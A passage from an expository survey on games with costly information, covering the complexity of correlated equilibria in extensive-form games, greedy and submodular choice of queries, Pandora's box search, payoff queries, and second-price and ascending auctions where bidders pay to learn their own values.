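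Finding the best correlated equilibrium is a separate problem. Von Stengel and Forges described all the extensive-form correlated equilibria of a two-player game with a manageable number of linear constraints, but only for games without chance moves, and a Socratic game starts with a chance move. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) covers games in which both players see the chance moves. This result applies when queries are public, because the answers can be modeled as chance moves that both players see after they have asked.

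Finding the best equilibrium is much harder for the normal-form version. Cheval and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) that deciding whether any equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a chosen threshold is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Florian Horn proved in 2026 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for trees with chance moves, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. These results concern game trees of any depth, so they may not hold for Socratic games, in which each player moves only twice.

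### Learning from repeated play

Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator if they play the same game many times. A campaign's average swap regret is the most it could have gained per round by replacing plans with others, making the same replacement every time it used a given plan. If no player's average swap regret exceeds ε, a mediator who picked a past round at random and recommended the plans used in it would create a correlated equilibrium with an error of at most ε.

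Methods known before 2023 needed more rounds than a player had strategies, which is infeasible when one query has 3⁵⁰ response functions. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, independently found methods whose number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies. The natural logarithm of 3⁵⁰ is about 55.

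Dagan and colleagues start with any method that does nearly as well as the best single fixed strategy, which is a much easier standard to meet than low swap regret. If that method comes within ε of the standard in M rounds, theirs brings average swap regret below ε + 1/d in M^d rounds. The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game for any fixed error, but it grows very quickly as the error shrinks. For example, it is 10²⁰ when M = 100 and d = 10.

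Both papers cover the normal-form version, so they give an efficient way to find an approximate answer to the 2006 question under all three rules about queries, as long as the permitted error stays fixed as the games get larger. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is harder. Peng and Rubinstein point out that it is PPAD-hard for two-player Bayesian games, even with a fixed error and a fixed number of actions.

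Learning cannot do much better. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner who wants a guarantee against every possible opponent sometimes needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of either the tree's size or 1/ε. The proof does not rule out a faster algorithm that knows the whole game and computes an equilibrium directly. Learning is much faster in the sealed-envelope version. With the method in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026), the error after T rounds is proportional to log T / T, compared with 1/√T under earlier general guarantees.

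### Exact equilibria in 2026

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), another paper by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, lists as open the problem of efficiently computing normal-form correlated equilibria to high accuracy in game trees. It lists an intermediate version, the linear correlated equilibrium, as already solved. In this version, players can change their recommended plans only by applying a linear function to them. This is a stronger requirement than the version with sealed envelopes, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still compute such an equilibrium.

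In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium in a game tree is in PPAD, for any number of players with perfect memory. For two players, this result already followed from earlier work, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. With three or more players, a Nash equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, which an algorithm cannot output exactly.

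The method starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium and treats it as a set of recommendations that players could gain at most slightly by disobeying. It reduces these to a short list of plan combinations without changing how much anyone could gain. A linear program then adjusts the probabilities on the list until nobody can gain by disobeying. This step always succeeds if the approximation is good enough, because the smallest gain achievable by adjusting the probabilities on a given list is either zero or larger than a bound that can be calculated in advance.

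For two players with five observable queries each, ten signals per query and three actions, the list needs at most 255,025 combinations. Cheval and colleagues also proved that finding an equilibrium with a list this short is PPAD-complete for two-player game trees in general. In their proof, a coin toss that both players see decides whether they play a matching game or a game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. In the matching game, one player wins if both choose the same label and the other wins if the labels differ, so both must be unpredictable. That unpredictability uses up almost all the variety that a short list allows, so the players' actions in the hard game must be nearly independent, which makes them an approximate Nash equilibrium.

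Cheval and colleagues leave open whether allowing a longer list would make an equilibrium easier to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) that, if the required accuracy is high enough, the problem remains PPAD-hard in polytope games for lists of any polynomial length. Polytope games are a wider class in which a strategy is any point in a region with flat sides. Neither proof settles the question for Socratic games, because the matching game in Cheval and colleagues' proof takes many rounds and polytope games need not correspond to game trees.

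## Choosing which questions to buy

A query can bundle several questions, so a player who can choose freely from 20 questions has 2²⁰ possible queries, just over a million, and each extra question doubles the number. The algorithms for finding equilibria go through a player's queries one by one, so their running time grows at the same rate. Lepinski and colleagues consider this case at the end of their paper, where they set the price of a bundle to the sum of the prices of its questions.

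### Three kinds of question

A player could buy three natural kinds of question. A comparison query asks which of two actions is better against a particular action by the opponent. A strategy query asks for one action's payoff against each action the opponent might take. A world-identity query asks whether a particular world is the real one.

The campaign game has only two worlds, so any of these questions would identify the decisive state. They differ when there are more worlds. Suppose a person with no opponent is choosing between two jobs, each worth a whole number of points from 1 to 10, so there are 100 possible worlds. Asking which job is better sorts the worlds into three groups: 45 in which the first job is better, 45 in which the second is, and 10 ties. Asking what the first job is worth sorts them into ten groups of ten. Asking whether one particular world is real only separates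 it from the other 99. The person needs only the comparison to choose the best job, although it always leaves at least ten worlds possible.

When questions are expensive, few bundles are worth considering. If every question costs at least a third of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, no player can gain by buying more than three. With 20 questions, that leaves 1,351 bundles instead of about a million, which is few enough for the earlier algorithms to handle.

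### Why cheap questions are hard to choose between

Lepinski and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard when every question costs at most 1/|W|², where |W| is the number of worlds. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The result holds even when the worlds are constant-sum and Player II has only one action, so the difficulty comes from Player I's choice of questions and not from strategic interaction between the players.

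The proof starts from set cover, a standard NP-hard problem in which the task is to find the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every element on a list. An invented example shows how choosing sets can become choosing questions. A car is either sound or has exactly one of six faults, and all seven possibilities are equally likely. The owner can leave the car alone or order one of six repairs. The right choice pays 1 and any other pays 0. A mechanic offers three tests at 0.02 each, and each test identifies the fault if it is one the test covers.

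| Test | Faults it covers |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

An owner who buys no tests is right with probability 1/7. Each fault the tests cover adds another 1/7, or about 0.14, far more than a test costs. The owner should therefore cover all six faults with as few tests as possible. Tests A and B do this for a net payoff of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for all three tests and about 0.69 for test C alone.

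We can turn any set-cover problem into a car like this one, with a fault for each element and a test for each set. Covering one more fault is worth 1/|W| and costs at most 1/|W|², so the best bundle is always a smallest cover. With three tests, we can easily check every bundle by hand, but 60 tests make about 10¹⁸ bundles.

Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, found a related difficulty that arises even when there are no questions to choose between. They measure the value of perfect information as the informed player's expected payoff divided by the uninformed player's, and ask how large this ratio can be in a given decision tree if the payoffs can be any nonnegative numbers. For a buyer who faces equal odds of a good car and a lemon, the maximum is 2, because without an inspection the buyer may be right only half the time. In larger trees, deciding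 whether the maximum reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, though it becomes manageable if the player never confuses more than a few situations with each other.

### Buying greedily

An obvious shortcut is to buy the question that adds the most, then the one that adds the most to that, and so on. Lepinski and colleagues state that this greedy method secures a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result. Their reason is that the value of a set of questions is submodular, which means that a question adds less when the player already has more answers. If V(S) is the value of the set S before costs, then for any question q outside T,

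V(S ∪ {q}) − V(S) ≥ V(T ∪ {q}) − V(T) whenever T contains S

The car tests satisfy this condition. Test A adds 3/7 on its own but only 1/7 after test C, which already covers two of the faults that A covers.

To see where the 63 percent comes from, suppose a player may buy k questions. Adding the best k questions to those the player already has would close the whole gap between the current value and the best possible value. Under submodularity, the gains from adding each of those questions separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k or more of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k purchases, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent. For an owner who may buy two tests, this formula guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 75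 percent of the best possible value. The owner in the example buys C and then A or B, which covers five of the six faults.

But the value of questions is not always submodular. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a simple counterexample. Someone tosses two fair coins in secret, and a player gets 1 for correctly guessing whether they match. Seeing one coin is worth 0, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both is worth 1/2, because it raises the player's chance of guessing correctly from 1/2 to 1.

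This is a Socratic game with four worlds, two questions and an opponent with no decisions to make. If each answer costs 0.1, the player should buy both and expect 0.8. A greedy player finds that neither answer alone is worth 0.1, so buys nothing and expects 0.5. That is 62.5 percent of the best result, just short of the guaranteed fraction. The greedy method can easily do much worse. If the player has to guess the last digit of the sum of two secret digits, it gets 0.1, while buying two cheap answers would bring nearly 1. The statement in the 2006 paper is therefore false in general.

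If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can always secure even a small fraction of the gain available from buying tests. Suppose the owner of the car decides only whether it is sound or faulty, again for a payoff of 1 if right. Without tests, the owner says "faulty" and is right six times out of seven. A bundle that misses even one fault does not improve on this, because when its tests find nothing, the car is still at least as likely to be faulty as sound. A bundle that covers every fault makes the owner always right, which adds 1/7 to the expected payoff. At 0.06 per test, two tests are worth buying for this and three are not, so the owner gains only by finding a cover of two. An algorithm that always secured some positive fraction of the gain would therefore have to solve set cover, which is NP-hard.

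Chen and Waggoner prove a stronger result for algorithms that can look up what a bundle is worth but know nothing else about the problem. If the player can buy 20 of 40 questions and only one bundle of 20 is worth anything, finding it could take 138 billion lookups. An algorithm for a Socratic game has more information, because the game's description lists every world, but a game about 40 independent coins would have a trillion worlds to list.

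Prices cause a separate problem, even when the value is submodular. Suppose a player gets 0.2 for each of ten hidden coins they guess correctly, so that seeing a coin is worth 0.1. A look at one coin costs 0.01, and a report on all ten costs 0.9. A greedy player buys the report, because its net gain of 0.1 is larger than the 0.09 from a single look, and then has nothing left to learn. Buying ten single looks instead would bring a net gain of 0.9.

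Ranking questions by value per unit of price would avoid this problem. But a bundle with 63 percent of the best value can still cost more than it is worth. If the best bundle is worth 1 and costs 0.8, a bundle worth 0.63 at the same price loses 0.17.

### Questions that replace or complete each other

Chen and Waggoner call questions substitutes if their value is submodular and complements if each answer makes the others more valuable. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds tend to be substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close. When questions are substitutes, efficient algorithms can guarantee about 63 percent of the best value, whether the player has a fixed number of purchases or a fixed budget. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless NP-hard problems can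 be solved efficiently.

Whether two questions are substitutes depends on the decision as well as the questions. Suppose a car is sound with probability 0.9, and two mechanics independently give the right verdict 80 percent of the time. The buyer gets 1 for buying a sound car or refusing a faulty one. One bad report lowers the probability that the car is sound to about 0.69, so the buyer still buys it. Two bad reports lower it to 0.36, and the buyer refuses. Each report alone is therefore worth nothing, but together they are worth 0.028. The same reports would be substitutes for a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth. Chen and Waggoner prove that, under this score, any reports are substitutes if their errors are independent once the truth is fixed.

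They also prove that the only questions that are substitutes for every decision are those that repeat one another at least some of the time. Limiting the list of questions is therefore not enough to make the 2006 claim true. The payoffs must suit the questions too, and in a game a player's payoffs depend on the opponent's strategy. For example, Player I might earn 1 for correctly guessing the first coin when Player II plays left, and 1 for correctly guessing whether the coins match when Player II plays right. The same two questions are then complements only when Player II plays right.

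According to *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026), one source of information can lower the value of another for a given decision only if its answers can change which action is best. In the matching game, seeing the first coin never makes either guess better than the other, so it cannot reduce the value of seeing the second.

Their main example has three states, three actions and two imperfect tests. At one set of starting beliefs, the first test never changes the best action, so it is worth nothing by itself, but it raises the value of the second test by a quarter, from 3/44 to 15/176. It does this because it often rules out a state about which the second test has little to add. At other beliefs, both tests bear on the same choice between two actions, and the first lowers the value of the second from 2.5 to about 0.09. A test that can change the best action can also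 make another test more valuable. At a third set of beliefs, either test can change the best action, and the first more than doubles the value of the second because the two tests concern different alternatives.

### Buying one answer at a time

A player who can wait for each answer before buying the next can save money. The owner with six repairs to choose from needs both tests, A and B, only if the first finds nothing. That happens with probability 4/7, so the expected bill falls from 0.04 to about 0.03.

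Greedy buying can also work step by step, but it needs a stronger condition. Chen and Waggoner show that it guarantees at least 63 percent of the best value from a fixed number of purchases if no answer the player might receive makes another question more valuable. Questions that are ordinary substitutes only have to meet this condition on average.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman 1979) solves one important case exactly. A searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes that contain unknown prizes. She pays to open each box and may keep only one of the prizes she finds. The boxes are independent, so opening one reveals nothing about the others. In the terms of the 2006 paper, opening a box is a strategy query with no opponent, since it reveals the payoff of a single action.

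Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, the size of a prize in hand that would leave Pandora indifferent between stopping and opening that box as her last. If the box costs c and contains the random prize x, then z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right side is the amount by which Pandora expects the box to improve on z. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once her best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

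Weitzman's example is a company developing two technologies, of which it will use only one. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a version without his delays and interest rate:

| | Possible prizes | Cost | Expected prize minus cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 55 or 100, equally likely | 15 | 62.5 | 70 |
| Box B | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 20 | 28 | 140 |

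For A, the equation is 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70. For B, it is 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140. Pandora should therefore open B first, even though A looks better in almost every respect. If B contains 240, she stops. If it is empty, she opens A. Her expected payoff is −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78. If she opened A first, she would still open B whatever she found, and her expected payoff would be only 75. The difference of 3 is the cost of opening A multiplied by the 20 percent chance that B makes opening A unnecessary.

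A box's reservation value depends only on prizes above z. Reducing A's lower prize from 55 to 0 would not change A's place in the order, but it would make the whole search less valuable. Boxes with a small chance of a large prize therefore tend to come first.

The rule does not cover boxes whose contents are related, and it cannot solve the matching game, where the payoff depends on two answers at once. Weitzman also requires Pandora to open a box before taking its prize. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that requirement and finds that the best order and the best time to stop can change. In the example, Pandora should still open B first, but if B is empty she should take A unopened, which raises her expected payoff from 78 to 90. Doval's version is closer to a Socratic game, where a player may choose any action without asking about it.

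### When a rival is watching or hiding

In Weitzman's model, the search does not affect what is in the boxes. But if two companies are developing technologies for the same market, a technology's value to one of them may depend on what the other finds and chooses, in which case its reservation value is no longer a fixed number.

A rival may also learn from the order of the questions. Someone who sees the company start work on A can infer that B failed, even if the company keeps its results secret. When a player can choose each query based on the previous answer, a rival who sees only the queries can learn something about the answers.

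In other games the rival decides what is in the boxes. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) covers zero-sum games in which one player hides an object and the other wants to find it quickly. If the searcher knows the probability that each box holds the object, and searching the right box always finds it, the best strategy is to search the boxes in descending order of probability divided by search time.

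Suppose two boxes take 1 and 2 minutes to search. If the hider is equally likely to use either box, the searcher should start with the quick one, and the search takes 2 minutes on average. But a hider who expected this would always use the slow box, and the search would take 3 minutes. In equilibrium, the hider uses the quick box with probability 1/3. This makes the ratio of probability to search time the same for both boxes, so the searcher can't use that index to decide where to begin. The searcher also starts with the quick box with probability 1/3, and the search takes 7/3 minutes on average.

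The boxes can also be players. In *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (2021), each box chooses how much an inspection will reveal, as a seller might, to influence when the searcher opens it.

### Asking again and again

Answers can also go out of date. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025) studies a chase across a bounded area in which the pursuer can ask for the evader's position at any moment. Each request also reveals the pursuer's position, and the evader may then shoot the pursuer. The probability of a hit is 1/2 at a distance called the shooting radius and halves with each additional radius of distance. Earlier work had found that asking at regular intervals was best in a simpler zero-sum game where the evader could not shoot.

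La Gatta and colleagues trained both sides by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They then compared their pursuer with others over 500 test chases:

| When the pursuer asks | Catches the evader | Evader shoots it | Time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
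| When its trained policy chooses to | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

Asking every 5 steps was no more successful than never asking. The trained pursuer did modestly better than one that asked every 40 steps, with fewer deaths. It also predicted where the evader had gone, and its estimated uncertainty tended to rise just before it asked again.

La Gatta and colleagues also estimate the highest price per query that a pursuer could pay without losing money overall. They divide its expected payoff when queries carry no direct charge by the average number of queries it makes. A pursuer that expected a payoff of 100 and made five queries could pay 20 for each and break even without changing its strategy. In their experiments this price was 42.3 when both sides predicted each other's position, 52.1 when only the pursuer did, and 13.1 when only the evader did. They prove that the estimate is a lower bound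 on the true maximum if the game is zero-sum and the strategies are in equilibrium. Their own game is not zero-sum, and training does not guarantee an equilibrium, so the estimates are more useful for comparison than as exact prices.

### Questions from outside the game

Computer scientists also use the word "query" in a different sense. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues, 2013), an outside analyst asks the questions in order to compute an equilibrium. The analyst knows which actions are available to each player but none of the payoffs. In a payoff query, the analyst specifies one action for each player and learns what they would all receive, perhaps from a simulation. The analyst has no prior and no stake in the game, and wants to ask as few questions as possible.

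Fearnley and colleagues prove that finding an exact equilibrium when two players have k actions each can take all k² queries, even in a zero-sum game. Their example takes a matching game, in which one player wins if both choose the same action, and changes every payoff slightly. The equilibrium mixes all the actions, and its probabilities depend on every payoff.

An approximate answer takes far fewer queries. 2k − 1 queries are enough to find strategies from which neither player could gain more than 1/2 by switching, if each player has k actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The analyst queries each of Player II's actions against Player I's first action and picks Player II's best reply, then queries each of Player I's actions against that reply and picks Player I's best response. Player II plays the reply, and Player I plays the first action or the best response with probability 1/2 each.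 For 100 actions each, this takes 199 queries.

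## Bidders who must pay to find out what an item is worth to them

A company that wants to buy another at auction can spend months examining it and pay large legal fees before bidding. Only one bidder wins, so the others have paid to value a company they don't get to buy.

Most work on this problem uses the second-price (Vickrey) auction. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know their own value can bid it, because no other bid does better, whatever the others do. In *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*, Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2007) studied bidders who must pay to learn their own value.

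### Two bidders and one query

In the simplest case, an item is worth either 0 or 1 to each of two bidders, with equal probability, and their values are independent. Each bidder can pay c, which is less than 0.25, to learn their own value, and neither sees whether the other has done so. This is a Socratic game with secret queries and four possible worlds, one for each pair of values. A bidder who has learned their value bids that amount, and one who has not bids the expected value of 0.5.

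If both bidders pay c to learn their values, each gains only when their own value is 1 and the other's is 0. This happens a quarter of the time, and the winner then pays nothing for the item, so each bidder expects 0.25 − c. If only one bidder learns their value, that bidder wins when it is 1 and pays 0.5 for the item. This happens half the time, so they also expect 0.25 − c. The uninformed bidder wins whenever the informed one bids 0, and gets an item worth 0.5 on average for nothing. This also happens half the time, so the uninformed bidder expects 0.25. If neither learns their value, each expects 0, because the winner pays 0.5 for an item worth 0.5 on average.

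| | First bidder's payoff | Second bidder's payoff | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask | 0.25 − c | 0.25 − c | 0.25 |
| Only the first asks | 0.25 − c | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the second asks | 0.25 | 0.25 − c | 0.25 |
| Neither asks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If one bidder pays c to learn what the item is worth to them, the other does better not to pay to learn, earning 0.25 instead of 0.25 − c. If one bidder does not pay to learn, the other does better to do so, earning 0.25 − c instead of 0. The game therefore has two asymmetric equilibria, in which exactly one bidder pays to learn, and each bidder prefers the equilibrium in which the other pays.

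In another equilibrium, both bidders randomise. Let p be the probability that the rival asks. A bidder gets 0.25 − c from asking, whatever the rival does, and 0.25p from not asking. These are equal when p = 1 − 4c. If c is 0.1, each bidder asks with probability 0.6.

In the lopsided equilibria, the seller earns 0.25 on average, whatever the query costs. In the mixed equilibrium, both bidders stay ignorant with probability (4c)², and revenue is then 0.5, so average revenue is 0.25 + 4c². If a query costs 0.1, average revenue in the mixed equilibrium is 0.29 and each bidder expects 0.15, while in a lopsided equilibrium one bidder expects 0.15 and the other 0.25. If the seller tossed a coin to choose which bidder to tell to ask, both would have a reason to obey, and each would expect 0.2 before the toss. The seller would earn 0.04 less than in the mixed equilibrium, though Thompson and Leyton-Brown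 attribute this loss to the small number of bidders.

The 2006 linear program does not cover even this small auction. When the item is worth 1 to both bidders, their payoffs before query costs add up to 1 minus the lower bid, and this total cannot be split into one term for each bidder.

### More bidders

Suppose k bidders pay to learn their values and at least one other does not. An informed bidder gains only if their own value is 1 and the other k − 1 informed bidders all have a value of 0, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. They then buy an item worth 1 for 0.5, so their expected gain before subtracting the cost of learning is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. Each additional informed bidder halves this gain.

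In an equilibrium without randomising, bidders keep asking as long as this gain covers the cost. With n bidders, the number who ask is

min(n − 1, ⌊−log₂ c⌋ − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding down. At a cost of 0.01, −log₂ c is about 6.64, so the second number is 6 − 1 = 5. A fifth person who asks gains 1/64, or about 0.016, and a sixth would gain only 1/128, or about 0.008. Five therefore ask if there are at least six bidders. With fewer than six, all but one ask. The last bidder has no use for the answer, because an uninformed bid of 0.5 wins only when everyone else's value is 0, and the item is then free.

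Cutting the cost from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of bidders who pay to learn their value only from 5 to 12, so most bidders in a large auction stay uninformed even when information is cheap. At a cost of 0.01 with seven or more bidders, at least two uninformed bidders bid 0.5, which keeps the price from falling below 0.5. The price rises to 1 if two or more of the five informed bidders have a value of 1, which happens 81 percent of the time. The seller therefore expects a price of about 0.91, and adding more bidders does not raise it.

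If all bidders pay to learn their values with the same probability, that probability falls as the number of bidders grows. The average number who pay cannot fall to zero, though, because learning would be profitable if hardly anyone else did it. When learning costs 0.01, this average approaches about 6.4 and revenue approaches about 0.92. These limits follow from Thompson and Leyton-Brown's own payoffs, although they write that revenue would eventually fall to 0.5, its level when nobody learns.

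Bidders still have trouble agreeing who should ask what when questions are free but limited. Suppose each of two bidders has a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and may ask one free yes-or-no question of the form "is my value above q?" If both choose q = 1/2, each expects a payoff of 0.125, but either could do better by changing cutoff. In the only equilibria without randomising, one bidder asks about 1/3 and the other about 2/3, and each expects about 0.148. They gain from asking different questions because equal bids leave the winner with no expected profit.

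### An easy bid and a hard query

A bidder with an expected value of 0.5 should bid 0.5 whatever anyone else does, because the bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Raising it to 0.7 would add only wins at prices between 0.5 and 0.7, which lose money on average, and lowering it to 0.3 would give up wins that make money on average.

This argument depends on three conditions. First, a bidder must learn nothing about the item's value from winning. This holds if the bidders' values are unrelated and nobody else has information about the bidder's own value. It fails at an oil auction, because the tract is worth much the same to every company, and the winner may be the one whose geologists were too optimistic. Second, bidders must finish learning before they bid. Third, the bidder must care only about the average payoff. Thompson and Leyton-Brown credit Tuomas Sandholm with showing,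 in 2000, that bidding one's expected value is not dominant for people who dislike risk.

Whether a bidder should pay to learn an item's value depends on what the rival does. At a cost of 0.1, paying is the right choice only if the rival stays uninformed, so even bidders who know exactly how to bid have to guess what others have learned.

Still, a second-price auction gives each bidder the right incentive in one important sense, because in this example each query raises the payoff of the bidder who makes it by exactly as much as it raises the total value. Without any queries, the item goes to someone who values it at 0.5 on average. If one bidder makes a query, the winner's average value rises to 0.75, because that bidder takes the item if it is worth 1 to them and the uninformed bidder gets it otherwise. A second query leaves the average at 0.75. The first query therefore adds 0.25 to both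 the total value and the payoff of the bidder who makes it, and the second adds nothing to either.

Bergemann and Välimäki proved the general version in 2002. When values are private and independent, a Vickrey-type auction charges each bidder for the loss they impose on everyone else. Each bidder's net gain is then their own contribution to the total value, so learning what the item is worth to them benefits them as much as it benefits the group. The result does not help bidders coordinate. In the mixed equilibrium, each bidder responds optimally to the other's probability of paying to learn their value, but sometimes both pay and sometimes neither does.

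The private value of information no longer matches its social value when the item is worth the same to everyone. Suppose it is worth either 0 or 1 to both bidders, with equal probability, and one of them secretly finds out which while the other bids 0.5. The informed bidder buys only when the item is worth 1 and gains 0.25 on average. But the total value is the same whoever gets the item, so any money spent on the query is wasted. Bergemann and Välimäki showed that in purely common-value auctions bidders learn either too much or too little, and that no design can both use their information efficiently and give them the right incentive to acquire it.

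### Measuring the waste

Larson and Sandholm (2003), in *Miscomputing Ratio*, proposed a measure of how much selfish decisions about learning reduce the total payoff. They imagine a controller who decides what each bidder works out but leaves the bidding to them. The miscomputing ratio is the highest total payoff this controller could achieve, divided by the lowest total in any Nash equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that selfish decisions about learning do not reduce the total payoff.

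In the two-bidder auction with a query cost of 0.1, the controller would have exactly one bidder ask. The total payoff, including the seller's, would be 0.65, compared with 0.59 in the mixed equilibrium, a ratio of about 1.1. Counting only the bidders' payoffs, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.3, or about 1.33.

Larson and Sandholm show that the ratio can be infinite if the seller's payoff is not counted. Their bidders must compute a value before they can use the item, as a delivery company must plan a route before carrying out a job. Suppose computing is free up to a deadline, and the best plans two companies can find make a job worth 10 to one and 9.9 to the other. Both compute, and the winner pays 9.9 and keeps 0.1. A controller would forbid the weaker company to compute, so the stronger one would win for nothing and keep 10. The ratio is 10 to 0.1, or 100, and it grows without limit as the two values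 get closer.

But the missing 9.9 goes to the seller, so calling this waste is misleading. Larson and Sandholm prove that when the seller's payoff is included, the ratio is exactly 1 whenever computing is free up to a deadline.

They also suggest that a small charge for computing can remove the bidders' loss. If each company must pay 0.05 to compute, the stronger one still gains by computing even if its rival does too. The weaker one cannot win, so it chooses not to compute. The charge has to be smaller than the gap of 0.1 between the two values, a condition that their proof omits. At a charge of 0.2, there is a second equilibrium in which only the weaker company computes and gets the job. It would be hard to persuade the auctioneer to accept even a well-chosen charge, because revenue from the bids would fall from 9.9 to 0.

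### Waiting for the price to rise

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders must decide whether to pay to learn what the item is worth to them before they know how strong the competition is. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so an unsure bidder can see who drops out before deciding. In a 2007 comparison of the two formats, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that this usually favours the ascending auction.

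An invented example shows why. An item is worth 0 or 10 to Anna with equal probability, and she can pay 1 to find out which. Ben values it at 4. Carla values it at 12 with probability 1/4 and at 1 otherwise. Ben and Carla know their own values, and Anna knows these odds.

In a sealed second-price auction, Anna should pay 1 to learn her value before she bids. If Carla's value is 1, Anna can then buy at Ben's price of 4 when the item is worth 10 to her, which earns her 3 on average. Her expected payoff is 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25, compared with 0.75 if she bids 5 without learning her value. In an ascending auction, she can wait until the price passes 1, then pay to learn her value if Carla has dropped out and leave if Carla is still in. Her expected payoff is 0.75 × (3 − 1) = 1.5, which is 0.25 higher because she no longer pays for the information when Carla stays in.

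If Carla's value is instead 12 three times out of four, Anna asks more often in the ascending auction than in the sealed-bid one. Asking before a sealed bid would cost her more than it brought in, so she would bid 5 and expect a gain of 0.25. In the ascending auction she would still ask whenever Carla dropped out, and expect 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Asking is worthwhile there because the rising price lets her wait to pay until she knows she has a chance of winning.

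In *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, Rasmusen (2006) reports that Compte and Jehiel also found that ascending auctions bring in more revenue if there are enough bidders. With only two bidders, the seller can lose revenue. The lower of the two values sets the price, so an uncertain bidder who discovers that the item is worth little to them brings the price down.

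None of this helps if learning an item's value takes longer than the auction. Thompson and Leyton-Brown give the example of an offshore oil field, where a bidder may need to drill test wells, which can't be done between one bid and the next.

### Bidding in the last minute

Rasmusen uses the cost of learning an item's value to explain why people on eBay often bid just before an auction closes, a practice called sniping. On eBay, a bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the site raises their bid automatically as others compete. In Rasmusen's opening story, a man named Jeff enters $2,100 for a custom-made amplifier. The next-highest limit is $1,400 until five minutes before the end, when other bids push the price to $2,150. Jeff thinks hard about the amplifier's value only then, and realises he would have paid $2,500, but the auction closes before he can bid again.

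In Rasmusen's model, one bidder knows their own value, while the other, the "victim", must spend both money and time to learn theirs. The informed bidder can bid early to make the victim work out their value, or bid late to prevent it.

Suppose the item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to the victim. The victim has entered a limit of 3 and will pay to learn the value if the price reaches that limit. Otherwise, the victim will raise the limit to 5 before the auction ends.

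| Informed bidder's value | Expected payoff from an early bid | Expected payoff from a last-minute bid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 |

An informed bidder with a value of 4 cannot beat an ignorant victim's limit of 5, so they can win only if the victim investigates and finds the item worthless. An investigation has this result half the time, and the informed bidder then wins at 3. An informed bidder with a value of 9 would win at 5 against an ignorant victim. Bidding early would lower the price to 3 half the time but lose the item the other half, so this bidder waits until it is too late for the victim to learn anything. In this example, waiting is better for informed bidders with values above 7.

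A sniper who made no early bid would arouse suspicion, so in Rasmusen's equilibrium a sniper also makes a small, random early bid to look like someone with a low value. Sniping becomes pointless if each new bid extends the auction, as it did on Amazon's auction site. It also fails if bidders must keep raising their bids or drop out for good, so this rule can increase the seller's revenue.

Rasmusen cites data collected by Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels that fit this difference. On eBay, 9 percent of bidders for computers and 16 percent of bidders for antiques bid in the last five minutes, compared with about 1 percent on Amazon. But most explanations of sniping predict fewer late bids when the deadline moves. When Roth and Ockenfels surveyed late bidders, 88 percent of those who replied said they had a clear idea from the start of what the item was worth to them. This suggests that many eBay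 bidders have little left to discover, but it does not refute the model, which is mainly about uncertainty among the snipers' rivals. Snipers might also bid late to avoid provoking inexperienced people who raise their bids each time someone outbids them.

### Looking into a rival's affairs

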